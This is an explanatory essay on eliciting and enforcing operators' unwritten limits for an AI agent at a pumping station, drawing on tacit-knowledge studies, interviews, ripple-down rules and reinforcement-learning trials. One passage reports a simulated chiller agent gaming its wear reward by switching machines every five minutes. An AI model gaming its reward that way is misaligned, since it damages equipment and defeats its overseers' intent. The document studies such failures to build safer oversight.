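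In *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995) later offered a less discouraging explanation: people who run the factory well see fewer of the situations in the questionnaire. In one question, 600 workers have just produced 6,000 tons and the factory now employs 900. The answer is 12,000 tons, but someone who runs the factory well rarely makes such a large change and so rarely sees its result. Someone who runs it badly moves across the whole range and sees many more of the 144 combinations of workforce and previous output.

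Buchner and colleagues repeated the task with 38 students, each of whom had 60 turns. As predicted, students who hit the target more often had seen fewer different combinations, and those who had seen more combinations answered more questions correctly. The average student got 5 of the 12 questions right, when guessing would have scored 3 at most. Buchner and colleagues expected this pattern only among people partway through learning, because a complete beginner should do badly at both control and questions, and someone who has worked out the equation should do well at both.

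An operator who has kept water moving through the main every winter for 20 years has never seen it freeze. She may know exactly what she does on a cold evening but not how quickly the water would freeze if she didn't do it. An interviewer should therefore ask her about situations she has handled, and ask whoever was on shift when something went wrong about the consequences.

Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, objected to this line of research because a questionnaire can show that knowledge is unconscious only if it is sensitive enough to detect everything the person is aware of. People who cannot state a rule often remember particular examples instead, and a question about the rule does not pick up those examples. They reviewed several kinds of experiment and concluded that nobody had satisfactorily established unconscious learning. Marescaux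 (1997), in *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?*, returned to the sugar factory task and also found little evidence of a sharp difference between what people can do in it and what they can report.

Shanks and St. John describe a 1988 study by Hayes and Broadbent in which people tried to make a simulated person friendly by choosing how to behave towards it. People described the relationship accurately when the simulated person's response depended on the choice they had just made, but very poorly when it depended on the choice before that. This suggests, though only tentatively, that operators will find delayed effects, such as slow wear, the hardest to explain. Later researchers could not reproduce the study's main finding, which concerned the effect of a distracting second task.

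In *Verbal Reports as Evidence of the Process Operator's Knowledge* (1979), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that verbal reports are useful, but warned that what operators say may not match what they do and that different ways of asking bring out different knowledge. Fifteen years later, Shanks and St. John's point about remembered examples gave interviewers a reason to ask for cases before rules.

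### Methods of asking

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for drawing out how experts think and decide. Zehnder, Law and Schmölzer (2019), in *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation*, put the number of published versions at more than 100. Four of these versions cover most of what an interviewer at a plant or a data centre would need.

The critical decision method starts from a real event. Beth Crandall, Gary Klein and their colleagues at the firm Klein Associates developed it to unpack experienced people's intuitive decisions, as Global Cognition explains in its introduction to the method. It usually has four steps:

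1. **Incident.** The operator chooses an event in which experience made a difference and tells the story without interruption.
2. **Timeline.** The interviewer retells it, and together they put the events in order and mark each point where the operator noticed something or made a choice.
3. **Deepening.** At each marked point, the interviewer asks what the operator saw or heard, what she expected to happen next, what else she could have done, and why she didn't do it.
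4. **What-if questions.** The interviewer changes a detail and asks whether the decision would change too. She also asks what a newcomer would have done.

Asking operators about the options they rejected helps uncover unwritten limits, because these limits mostly concern things operators don't do. An operator who is asked only to describe her job will list her actions and has no reason to mention the valve she leaves shut. The question about a newcomer is just as useful, since a newcomer who has read only the manual is in much the same position as the agent.

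In a think-aloud session, the operator works as usual and says whatever passes through her mind. The interviewer prompts her to keep talking but does not ask for reasons, because having to justify each step can change how a person works. In Berry and Broadbent's experiments, simply talking did not change performance. In an emergency, however, talking adds to an already heavy workload. Zehnder and colleagues therefore suggest using simulations, or showing staff a recording afterwards, perhaps one made with eye-tracking glasses. A session also captures only what happens that day, so one held in June will not show how the operator handles frost.

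The repertory grid, which the psychologist George Kelly introduced in the 1950s, draws out distinctions that people make easily but seldom name. Like the police officers' collection of noses, it gives people something to react to. The interviewer might list six winter nights from the station's records, pick three and ask how two of them were alike and different from the third. The operator might reply that two were "the kind that gets into the pipe" and the other was "just cold". The interviewer turns that contrast into a scale and asks her to rate all six nights on it. After several rounds with different sets of three, the grid shows which contrasts match the nights when she kept the pumps running.

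In teachback, a method associated with the cyberneticist Gordon Pask, the interviewer explains the operator's procedure back to her until she accepts the explanation. Hearing the rule stated too simply may remind her of an exception she would never have volunteered. Her acceptance means the interviewer has understood her, but she may still be wrong.

### An interview about frost

In this invented interview, an engineer named Ines wants to write down the pumping station's frost rule for the agent. She first asks Ruth, who has operated the station for 18 years, how she decides whether a night counts as frost. Ruth says you can just tell.

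Ines then asks for a particular night when this mattered. Ruth remembers a January evening when the forecast was only one degree below zero. She kept P1 running through the expensive hours, and the colleague who relieved her thought that was a waste of money.

They put together a timeline. Ruth walked round the site at 4 p.m. and decided at 4.20 to keep P1 on. Ines is puzzled that Ruth had already stopped filling the tank at 1 p.m. Ruth explains that the morning had been clear and very cold, so she suspected she would have to pump all evening. That sends more water up to the tank than the town uses in that time, so she wanted to leave room.

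Ines asks what Ruth saw on her walk, and Ruth says the handrail of the footbridge was white. The main crosses a stream under that bridge and is exposed for about 30 metres. Ruth has looked at the rail every winter afternoon for years without thinking of it as a method.

Next Ines changes the details and asks what Ruth would do if it were four below zero and windy, but the air was so dry that the rail stayed bare. Ruth hesitates. She would probably let the water rest, but she remembers a colleague who kept pumping on a night like that, and she isn't sure which of them was right. She says a newcomer would have read the forecast and stopped the pumps at five.

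Finally, Ines repeats the rule back to Ruth, saying that if the rail is white at 4 p.m., 15 litres a second must keep moving from 5 to 9 p.m. Ruth says the water has to move all night. The rule only seems limited to the evening because electricity is usually cheap after nine, so the pumps run then anyway.

| Stage of the interview | What Ines has added to her notes |
|---|---|
| Direct question | Keep water moving on frosty nights, which operators recognise |
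| Timeline | On a day that may turn frosty, leave room in the tank from early afternoon |
| Deepening | Frost means a white handrail at 4 p.m., because the main is exposed under the footbridge |
| What-if questions | The rail may mislead on dry, windy nights, and operators disagree about those |
| Teachback | The minimum flow applies all night, whatever the price |

An agent given only the sheet from the filing cabinet would have had the 15-litre figure but none of this. On a night when prices stayed high until midnight, an agent that had learned "from 5 to 9" would have let the water stand for three hours.

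The agent can't see the handrail either. Ines could have a thermometer fixed to the exposed pipe and write the limit as "flow of at least 15 litres a second whenever the pipe is colder than *T*". Ruth can't supply *T* because she has never measured it. Somebody would have to compare the thermometer's readings with operators' judgements over several cold nights, and ask an engineer about the windy ones. Most of the knowledge that looked somatic in this case turned out to be relational, but recognising a failing bearing by its sound might be harder to put into words.

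### How much the methods recover

The best-known evidence comes from a 1993 study of experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter used the critical decision method to learn how the nurses recognised the early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Zehnder and colleagues, 36% of the cues that led the nurses to a correct diagnosis were in neither the medical literature nor the training materials. The undocumented cues included poor muscle tone, swelling and what the nurses called "sick eyes", and they were later added to textbooks and training materials.

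These cues resemble unwritten limits because skilled staff acted on them, no document contained them, and staff could describe them when asked the right questions. The phrase "sick eyes" tells a student where to look, but she has to see some sick babies before she can use it. An agent would likewise need labelled images or recordings along with the name of a cue.

Surgeons leave out a great deal when they teach. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) analysed videos of three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut into the windpipe through the front of the neck. The analysis compared their teaching with a list of 46 steps compiled with three other surgeons. On average, the experts omitted:

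- 51% of the action steps, which say what to do;
- 71% of the clinical knowledge steps; and
- 73% of the decision steps.

The experts explained how to carry out an action only 13% of the time. All three also gave a structured interview about the procedure, in which they described an average of 44% of the steps without prompting and 66% with prompting.

An unwritten limit would usually come up in a decision step, so a plant that relies on ordinary explanations will probably miss many of its limits. Prompting helps, but a third of the steps were still missing afterwards. The true gap may be wider, because the list of 46 steps also came from interviews and so leaves out anything no surgeon mentioned. The study covered only three experts and one procedure, so its percentages may not hold for other kinds of work.

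Interviewing several experts fills some of the gaps. In *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011) interviewed six trauma surgeons separately about the same neck procedure. They asked about its goal, equipment and steps, the reasons for and against performing it, the conditions attached to each choice, and the standard for doing it well. Each surgeon corrected a write-up of their own interview. The researchers then merged the six write-ups into one document, which all the surgeons reviewed.

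They randomly assigned 26 medical students and junior surgeons to the usual course or to one based on the merged document. On a 19-point checklist for performing the procedure on a model, the group that took the new course averaged 17.75 and the other group averaged 15.14. The two groups scored about the same on a written test so, as in the sugar factory, the difference showed in what people did but not in their answers to questions.

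The trainees also rated their own confidence. One of the largest gaps was in recognising when *not* to perform the procedure, which averaged 9.0 out of 10 with the new course and 5.1 without it. Unwritten limits contain this kind of knowledge, but the ratings are self-reported, and the group sizes given for them don't match those of the trial. One of the interviewed surgeons also taught the new course, so some of the benefit may have come from the teacher.

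Zehnder and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which teaching based on such interviews improved results by 0.87 standard deviations, a large effect. They also note that the interviews are slow and tedious, that their quality depends on who counts as an expert, and that what staff know in one hospital may not hold in another. All these trials measured human learners, who could fill gaps in the material with common sense and practice. An agent may need the limits spelled out more fully.

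### Controllers built from operators' rules

Cement kilns are the classic example of machines controlled using what operators said. A kiln is a long, slowly turning tube in which a flame heats ground limestone and clay to about 1,450 °C. Engineers had no good mathematical model of the process, so operators controlled it by watching the flame and a few instruments.

In the late 1970s, Lauritz Holmblad and Jens-Jørgen Østergaard of F.L. Smidth, a Danish maker of cement machinery, built fuzzy-logic controllers from operators' rules. Fuzzy logic lets a statement be partly true. Suppose one rule raises the fuel by 2% when the burning zone is "cool", and another leaves the fuel unchanged when the zone is "normal". If a reading counts as 0.7 cool and 0.3 normal, the controller raises the fuel by 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 0% = 1.4%. Operators can keep their own vague words, and engineers only have to decide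 how well each reading fits each word.

Holmblad and Østergaard described the successful control of a kiln in 1982, and F.L. Smidth later sold the system to cement plants. So rules that operators can state may be enough to run a difficult process, even when nobody can write down the physics.

But the kiln was a favourable case. Operators adjusted it many times a day, so they practised the rules often and soon saw the effect of a bad one. Much of their knowledge was also in print. Peray and Waddell's 1972 handbook for kiln operators listed an action for each of the 27 combinations of low, normal and high in three measurements. Operators get far less practice with a rule that matters on five nights a year, or one against touching a valve, and almost no feedback on it.

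The builders of expert systems, programs that reason from specialists' rules, struggled to get the knowledge out of the specialists. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who helped create the field, argued in the 1970s that this was the difficult part, and it became known as the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. An engineer had to interview a specialist, turn the answers into rules, run the program, show the specialist its mistakes and start again. This could take months for a few hundred rules, and each new rule might interfere with the old ones. *Expert Mind* (Cervera, 2026) describes the early systems as effective in narrow fields but brittle, expensive to maintain and always dependent on the experts.

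Interviews take a lot of skilled people's time, and experts leave things out however long the interviews last. These two causes of the bottleneck need different remedies. One response, known as ripple-down rules, was to have experts correct the program case by case instead of explaining everything in advance, and language models offer another.

### Language models as interviewers

A language model can interview every operator on every shift at little cost, and it can transcribe and sort the answers, which solves the problem of the time that interviews take. It is less clear whether a model also draws out what experts omit.

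Much of the research concerns software projects, where an analyst interviews future users about what a program should do. Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025), in *LLMREI*, found that their chatbot made about as many interviewing errors as people do, adapted its questions to the context and obtained a large portion of the requirements. Needs that users don't think to mention are harder to uncover. *ReqElicitGym* (2026) provides a test environment for such interviews. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) reports that, in a study of six widely used models there, free-form chat often failed to uncover implicit requirements systematically and began with generic questions. It therefore gives the model a structure drawn from interviewing experience. Human interviewers also learned to use structures, such as the critical decision method.

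*Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) starts from Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell. In simulated companies, a language-model agent had to work out what a company's data table meant by questioning employees, who were also language models. Facts about the table first spread through the company like an infection, beginning with one employee who knew everything. The agent then started with someone at the bottom of the hierarchy. After each answer, it revised its description of the table, criticised the result and chose what to ask next or whom to ask.

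The agent achieved what Zuin and colleagues call full-knowledge recall in 820 of 864 simulations (94.9%), meaning that its final description mentioned every column of the table. But the agent knew the column names from the start, so the figure is a weak measure of how much it learned. A language model acting as judge scored the column descriptions on a scale from 1 to 5, giving them an average of 4.4 for faithfulness to the original and 2.7 for coherence.

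The simulation tests whether an agent can find the right people. In most runs, the agent succeeded without reaching the employee who knew everything, though it needed an average of about 36 contacts in companies of 200 people, compared with 9 in companies of 20. Finding the right people is useful for relational knowledge, which may be known only to one person on another shift.

Polanyi's problem could not arise in the simulation, because each employee's knowledge was a piece of text that the employee could repeat when asked. None of them knew anything they had never thought to mention, like the white handrail. Their knowledge was incomplete, but they had no mistaken habits and no jobs to protect. GPT-4o mini, the model that played all the parts, is also long out of date. A newer model would probably ask better questions, but the simulated employees would still have no tacit knowledge. Zuin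 and colleagues have since begun using the agent with real staff at their employer, Kunumi. They report better documentation as a preliminary result but give no figures.

Cervera's *Expert Mind*, published in March 2026, is a design for preserving experts' knowledge in the energy industry. It combines structured interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with think-aloud sessions and existing material such as reports and emails. A language model would extract four kinds of item from the transcripts: facts, decision criteria, signs of an anomaly, and lessons learned. The expert would check each item before it entered a database. Staff could then ask questions of a chatbot that cited the items it based its answers on.

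Cervera has not yet tested the system and expects 78–85% of its factual answers to be accurate, a range taken from similar systems in other fields. Expert review of the items should catch misunderstandings, much as teachback does, but experts cannot easily notice what is missing from the list. Cervera acknowledges that people who struggle to put things into words will contribute less, and that the design doesn't capture knowledge spread across a team. In Collins's terms, the system would collect relational knowledge well, somatic knowledge poorly and collective knowledge hardly at all.

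Trials with real employees have mostly involved office work. *Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs* (2026) tested an interviewer that adjusts its questions to each person's expertise. The interviews were about employees' use of language models at work, so they don't show how well such a system would handle questions about a pump or a failing bearing. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) relies less on experts' explanations and infers what they know from their behaviour.

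### Whether operators want to tell an AI system

Even an operator who can state a limit may prefer not to. In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 61 professionals in management, sales, human resources and marketing a realistic problem from their own line of work, such as handling an employee's private complaint about a manager. Participants wrote down their decision and reasoning, then talked to two simulated colleagues who asked what to do and why. A language model turned their answers into a list of reusable knowledge, which participants could correct but changed little.

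Each participant then decided whether an organisation could reuse the material. Of the 31 told that human professionals would use it, 30 agreed, compared with 23 of the 30 told that AI systems would. Both groups worried that others would apply their knowledge out of context, but the AI group worried more about losing influence and being replaced. The sample is small, and people may share more freely in a paid study than at work, where their jobs are at stake.

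Cullen and Li (2025) found a similar reluctance in a large online survey experiment with full-time workers in the United States. Workers held back expertise once they realised that their employer could use data about their work to train an AI replacement. In Cullen and Li's economic model, giving each worker ownership of the data removed this reluctance, but one worker's data strengthens the employer's bargaining position against all the others, so everyone may end up worse off. A registered trial, *Creating AI Coworkers*, is designed to test a different incentive. Only half of the employees are offered the chance to earn recognition, career advancement and portable intellectual property for the AI coworkers they create.

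An interview with an operator can look complete when it isn't. An operator who fears for her job can describe every routine procedure and leave out the handrail, and the engineer couldn't tell whether she had withheld it or forgotten it. Song and colleagues found that people would be more willing to share with AI systems if they received credit and could correct, restrict or withdraw their contributions. Cervera's design goes further and lets experts have everything they contributed permanently deleted. That is reasonable for a person's knowledge but awkward for an operating limit. If Ruth withdrew her account of the frost rule after retiring, the agent would lose the limit while the main stayed just as exposed, so the station would need to confirm the rule independently and record it as its own before she left.

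## Learning limits from corrections, case by case

An operator who cannot state a limit in an interview may still object when an agent is about to break it. Experts can often tell that a situation is wrong even if they could not have listed in advance everything that would make it wrong. Kang, Preston and Compton's *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules* describes experts as good at judging cases but poor at stating their knowledge in abstract form. Corrections rely on the ability to judge cases, because operators object to particular actions and the limits accumulate from their objections.

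### Two cooling plants

Engineers at DeepMind, Google and Trane, which makes cooling and building control systems, encountered the asymmetry when they let a reinforcement learning agent run two cooling plants. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the work. One plant served several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. In these plants, chillers cool water, pumps circulate it through the buildings, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. Every five minutes the agent chose 12 settings, such as how many chillers to run and how cold to make the water. Its objective was to minimize energy use.

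The agent had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on its observations. A constraint on actions might say that one chiller's temperature setting must not exceed 42 °F. The agent can always obey this, because it chooses the setting. A constraint on observations concerns a sensor reading, such as a water temperature that must stay at or below 45 °F. The agent can only predict whether its settings will keep the reading there. In each five-minute round it therefore took these steps:

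1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that met all the constraints on actions.
2. For each combination, ten neural networks predicted the energy use and the constrained sensor readings over the next 15 minutes.
3. It discarded any combination whose predicted readings came too close to a limit. If the networks predicted 44 °F on average but disagreed by about 2 °F, the agent counted the reading as 46 °F and rejected the combination.
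4. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, and occasionally tried a promising one it was less sure of.

All this depended on having the right constraints. The engineers drew up the list beforehand with Trane and the facility managers. Luo and colleagues found that a manager could easily tell whether a particular situation violated a constraint, but that listing all the constraints in advance was very difficult, especially in mathematical form. The managers had never needed to state their limits so rigorously. Small breaches of some limits were acceptable, but the engineers found it very hard to quantify how much each breach mattered.

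The list was too strict in two ways. In some rounds the constraints conflicted and left no permitted action, so the agent handed control back to the plant's old controller, which followed fixed rules. The engineers had to find the conflicting constraints and work out with Trane which ones were necessary. The same problem could occur at the pumping station on a frosty night if the tank were already full, because the minimum flow would push the level above its written maximum. Ruth prevents this by habitually leaving room in the tank, but that habit isn't written into either limit.

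The engineers found other errors by regularly comparing the agent's decisions with the old controller's. Several times, the old controller had taken an action that the agent would also have chosen if the constraints had allowed it, so the engineers and Trane relaxed those constraints. People notice overly strict limits fairly quickly this way, because they see that the agent is stuck or that the old controller is doing better. A missing limit is harder to notice, because the agent keeps working and its energy figures look good.

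One constraint was a wear margin that prevented any chiller from turning on and off more than once every two hours. Before switching off a chiller, the agent therefore had to know whether the others could provide enough cooling for the next two hours. Most of its other decisions required looking only 5 to 15 minutes ahead. The engineers took this decision away from the learned model and wrote rules for it based on experts' knowledge and past data. They also gave the agent no control over the order in which the chillers switched on and off. Staff could change that order only every few weeks and had to balance each machine's running time over that period.

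The agent and the old controller ran each plant on alternate days for three months. The agent used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and met the constraints on observations about as often as the old controller. These results are good evidence that an agent can improve on a well-tuned controller while respecting a long list of limits. The trials were too short to test each change separately, so they don't show how much the corrections to the list contributed. The agent learned little from the old controller's logs, in which many settings never varied. The engineers relied on tests of the model's predictions before deploying a new version.

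A written wear margin can go badly wrong, as a follow-up in simulation shows. In *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Wong, Dutta and colleagues (2022) rewarded agents for using two chillers equally, which spreads the wear. One agent collected this reward by switching chillers on and off every five minutes, which would damage real machines, and it achieved the highest overall score. Penalties for frequent switching made it hard for agents to learn anything useful. Wong and colleagues could see from a plot that the behaviour was unacceptable, but they struggled to write a reward that excluded it.

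They solved this by dividing the work between two agents. One chose which chillers to run, then handed control for between five minutes and four hours to the other, which adjusted the water temperature. Together they ran each chiller for hours at a time and used 10% less energy than the agent that switched every five minutes. The two real plants had no such simulator for discovering bad behaviour safely. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) still lists dependence on accurate simulators among the main restrictions on reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward method that trained these agents.

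### Ripple-down rules

Luo and colleagues corrected their constraints through long discussions between engineers and managers. Ripple-down rules let the expert make each correction directly. The computer scientist Paul Compton and his co-author Jansen developed this method in the late 1980s, after struggling to maintain a medical expert system at the Garvan Institute in Sydney. According to Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, they concluded that experts never explain how they reach a conclusion but instead justify it, and that the justification depends on the case at hand and on what they are comparing it with.

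The expert therefore has to give a justification only when the system has made a mistake. The system keeps the case that prompted each rule, known as the rule's cornerstone case. When a rule gives the wrong answer, the expert supplies the right one and picks at least one feature that distinguishes the new case from the cornerstone case. The chosen features become the condition of a new rule, which the system attaches as an exception to the rule that failed. In the pure form of the method, nobody edits or deletes old rules.

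Suppose the pumping station puts such a system between the agent and the pumps. The system begins with one rule, "allow whatever the agent proposes", whose cornerstone case is an ordinary first start of P1. Ruth then makes three corrections over several weeks.

| Situation | What the system would do | Ruth's correction | Feature she picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, cheap electricity, tank at 3.4 m. The agent proposes P2's third start of the day | Allow it | Block it | P2 has already started twice today |
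| Saturday, expensive electricity, tank at 2.2 m during a fire. The agent proposes P2's third start | Block it | Allow it | The tank is below 2.5 m |
| Monday, tank at 2.3 m. The agent proposes P3's third start, although P3's motor tripped on its last one | Allow it | Block it | The motor tripped on its last start |

The resulting rules are nested:

- **Rule 0:** Allow whatever the agent proposes.
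  - **Rule 1:** But block a start if the pump has already started twice today.
    - **Rule 2:** But allow it if the tank is below 2.5 metres.
      - **Rule 3:** But block it if the pump's motor tripped on its last start.

The system works down the list as long as the conditions hold, then follows the last rule that applied. If the agent proposes a fourth start of P1 with the tank at 2.1 metres and no recent trip, rules 0, 1 and 2 apply but rule 3 does not, so the system allows the start. In an interview, Ruth would probably have said "no more than two starts a day" without mentioning the fire. She added the exception after the fire had happened, so she didn't have to foresee it.

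Attaching each exception in one place protects the earlier decisions. Rule 2 cannot affect a first or second start, so Ruth doesn't have to consider what else it might change. But she probably distrusts a motor that has tripped, however many times it has been started, and the system would still allow that motor's first start of the day until she corrected it separately. A later version reduces this repetition by letting several rules apply to a case at once. It also checks each new rule against all the stored cases that could reach it, and Richards reports that experts usually make a rule precise enough after considering two or three of these cases.

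The check ensures only that a new rule agrees with stored cases. In the second correction, Ruth could have picked "it is Saturday", which also distinguishes the fire from the earlier Tuesday. The system would have accepted this and allowed extra starts every Saturday until somebody objected. Ruth can pick only features that the system records. If it did not record motor trips, she could have blocked that one start but could not have written the rule until a sensor or a form supplied the missing fact.

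### Evidence from pathology laboratories

The first ripple-down system in routine use was PEIRS, which added comments to blood-test reports at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* says that it ran from 1991 to 1995, starting with about 200 rules written by a pathologist in training and growing to about 2,000. PEIRS commented on about 100 of the roughly 500 reports the laboratory issued each day, and a pathologist checked the comments. Kang and colleagues add that the system needed a programmer only at the start, to set up the data. It went out of use when the hospital installed a new information system that could not send it cases.

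A company founded by members of the group later sold the method to other laboratories. A pathologist at these laboratories typically takes a minute or two to add a rule, because she has already noticed what is wrong with the report. For one set of 3,000 rules, experts spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and at most 10 hours in each later year. That is at most 98 hours over eight years, or about two minutes a rule, whereas adding a few hundred rules to an early expert system could take months. Compton owns a small share of the company, but its customers have kept adding rules for years, which they would be unlikely to do if the rules were useless.

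Like the cement kiln, these laboratories are well suited to learning from corrections, because similar cases come up so often that mistakes appear quickly. Someone who understands the case can also catch a wrong comment before it reaches a doctor. Most of the rules are about what a set of results means, and a wrong interpretation does not alter the next patient's blood, whereas a wrong decision about a pump changes the tank level that the agent faces 15 minutes later.

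The rules can supplement a learned controller instead of replacing it. *Paul Compton's home page* describes using them as a wrapper around another system, whose answer stands unless a rule overrides it. One such wrapper detected duplicate invoices in 2009, and another improved a machine-learned assessment of credit risk in 2023. The station's rule 0 likewise leaves the agent's choice alone until Ruth has a reason to change it.

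*AutoSpec* (2026) uses similar rules for language-model agents. One example rule blocks any command that destroys files, unless the files are temporary. AutoSpec finds the exceptions through inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit recorded examples, so the expert doesn't have to name the distinguishing feature. This takes less of an operator's time, but the search can settle on an accidental feature like "Saturday" unless the examples include enough ordinary Saturdays.

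### Learning from a veto

Often an operator presses stop and gives no reason. The agent knows that she objected, but not which action she objected to, what made it wrong, or when it would be acceptable. She may not have been enforcing a limit, and perhaps wanted P2 free for maintenance or had misread the screen.

Robotics researchers have developed several ways to learn from such interruptions, and *UniIntervene++* (2026) summarises the main ones. In DAgger, the robot acts and an expert says what she would have done in the situations it reaches. HG-DAgger lets the supervisor decide when to take over. Both learn from the expert's actions. RLIF instead treats the moment of takeover as a negative reward, so the expert's correction does not have to be nearly optimal. This suits an operator who can tell that the station is developing a problem but isn't sure how best to correct it.

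Suppose the agent stops P1 at 2 p.m., starts P2 at 2.15, opens valve V7 at 2.30 and starts P3 at 2.45. Ruth takes over at 2.50. If the takeover counts as −1 and the agent discounts later consequences by 10% a step, the four actions receive the following blame:

| Action | Blame after one takeover |
|---|---|
| Start P3 | −1.00 |
| Open V7 | −0.90 |
| Start P2 | −0.81 |
| Stop P1 | −0.73 |

The last action receives the most blame because it came last, although Ruth was objecting to the valve. More takeovers would gradually show which action she objects to, as long as the agent sometimes starts P3 without opening V7. Her repair can show it sooner, because if she closes V7 and leaves P3 running, she was probably objecting to the valve. A one-line reason from her would remove the doubt.

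*Q-OIL* (2026) has since found evidence against blaming the latest action for a correction. The robot's current action was about equally good whether or not people took over at that moment. Takeovers followed a period of stalled or reversed progress. An operator may likewise step in because the agent has been starting pumps all day, even though the latest start was no worse than the first. To learn from such a correction, the agent needs the day's history, such as the number of starts so far, as well as the latest readings.

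The outcome after a takeover can also mislead the agent. If Ruth closes the valve, the day may end with a low bill and normal pressure. If the agent credits this success to all its decisions, it will learn that opening V7 was a good idea. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) avoids this error by crediting the final outcome only to what the robot does after the person hands back control. It uses the person's actions as demonstrations.

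### Why silence is weak approval

The lack of a correction doesn't show that an action was acceptable, because the operator may have been looking elsewhere or may have decided that interrupting wasn't worth the trouble. *MILE* (2025) models people's decision to intervene as depending on what they expect the robot to do, how bad the result would be, and how much trouble it is to intervene. They are more likely to step in when a robot handles a glass jar than when a mistake would do little harm.

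A rough calculation shows how little one silence is worth. Suppose that Ruth sees one in five of the agent's actions. When she sees a breach she stops it 90% of the time, and when she sees a harmless action she stops it by mistake 5% of the time. She therefore stops 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of all breaches and 0.2 × 0.05 = 1% of all harmless actions. If the agent begins with even odds that a certain action breaks a limit, the probability changes as follows:

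- After one stop, it rises from 50% to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.01) ≈ 95%.
- After one silence, it falls from 50% to 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.99) ≈ 45%.
- After ten silences and no stop, it falls to about 13%.

The last figure assumes that each silence is independent evidence. If the agent always takes the action at 3 a.m., when nobody is watching, even ten silences provide no evidence that the action is acceptable. Slow wear causes the same problem even when Ruth is watching closely, because she will stay silent if she cannot see that an extra start does any harm.

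An agent can ask instead of relying on silence. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) trains a monitor that checks each action a coding agent proposes and either allows it or intervenes, sometimes by pausing the agent until a person supplies missing information or authorisation. The training labels for past actions take account of how the task turned out and depend on whether intervening would have helped to complete it. An action that completes the task but breaks a do-not-touch rule might therefore receive the label "allow", unless the record contains somebody's objection.

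### The first breach and advice-only mode

The main objection to learning from corrections is that the agent may have to break a limit before anyone corrects it. This is tolerable if the result is one unnecessary pump start, but not if the main freezes and bursts, or if V7 turns out to be holding back something whose release nobody can undo.

The usual reply is to start the agent in advice-only mode, where it proposes actions and a person decides whether to carry them out. When the agent first suggests opening V7, Ruth refuses, and the station gets the rule without the valve moving. PEIRS worked much like this while a pathologist checked its comments. At the cooling plants, the agent's recommendations had no effect until an operator flipped a switch to let it take control. If the agent broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount, the plant automatically returned to the old controller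 until someone flipped the switch again.

Advice-only operation helps only with situations that arise during the trial. A trial from April to September would never give Ruth a reason to reject a plan for a frosty night. The cooling-plant trials lasted three months each, which would be too short to reveal most seasonal cautions. Ruth may also stop reading carefully if she has to approve 96 proposals a day, and approvals given that way are hardly better evidence than silence. She can judge wear more easily if the agent submits a plan for the whole day, because she can see on one page that the same pump starts five times.

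The agent also doesn't encounter the consequences of its own choices during the advice-only period. As long as Ruth rejects its unusual proposals, the station stays in conditions she would have created anyway. Once the agent takes control, it may reach conditions she has never seen and make mistakes there that nobody has corrected. DAgger addresses this by querying the expert about situations the learner has reached, but the learner has to act to reach them. The agent will therefore breach some limits for the first time only after the advice-only period, so the station still needs a way to stop it.

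The agent could instead act alone in familiar situations and ask in unfamiliar ones. Compton, Preston and colleagues call this "prudence" in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*. For each path through its rules, their system records the range of values from past cases and warns the expert when a new case falls outside that range. If the station had let the water rest only on evenings between 3 and 18 °C, a proposal to do so at −4 °C would trigger a warning and the agent would ask, even if no one had told it that frost mattered.

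When Compton and colleagues rebuilt 600 rules of a medical system this way, the method warned of every error but also gave unnecessary warnings in about 40% of cases. At the station's 96 decisions a day, that would mean about 38 unnecessary questions. In a larger study with simulated experts, the warnings caught many errors but not all. One weakness is that the method checks each measurement separately. If the station has already let water rest at −4 °C on sunny afternoons, and at 8 p.m. on mild evenings, then resting it at −4 °C at 8 p.m. raises no warning, because each value has occurred before. For an action that could burst the main, the station would do better to require Ruth's approval through at least one full winter.

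## Inferring limits from records of what operators did

Collecting operators' corrections for winter conditions takes months, but a station that has run for years already has records of many winters. Its control system has probably stored every pump start, valve position and tank level. If Ruth and her colleagues kept to their limits all that time, the records should contain no frosty night when the water stood still and no day when anybody opened V7.

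An agent can learn from these records without anyone having to break a limit, even if operators can't or won't explain the limits. Inferring limits this way is difficult because they concern what operators avoid, and the records list only what operators did.

### Copying what operators did

The simplest approach is behaviour cloning, which trains a model to predict the operator's action from the situation. The agent then does whatever the model predicts. It would leave valve V7 shut, because no example shows anybody opening it, and it would start the pumps about as often as the operators do. It could keep to many limits that nobody has identified.

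Cloning is sensitive to prediction errors, and the copied behaviour transfers poorly to a system that works differently, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024). If the model picks the operators' action in 99% of decisions and makes 96 decisions a day, it will match them throughout the day on only about 38% of days. One departure may take the tank to a level that the records hardly cover, where further errors are more likely. If the station replaced P2 with a larger pump, the recorded actions would no longer fit, although V7 should still stay shut.

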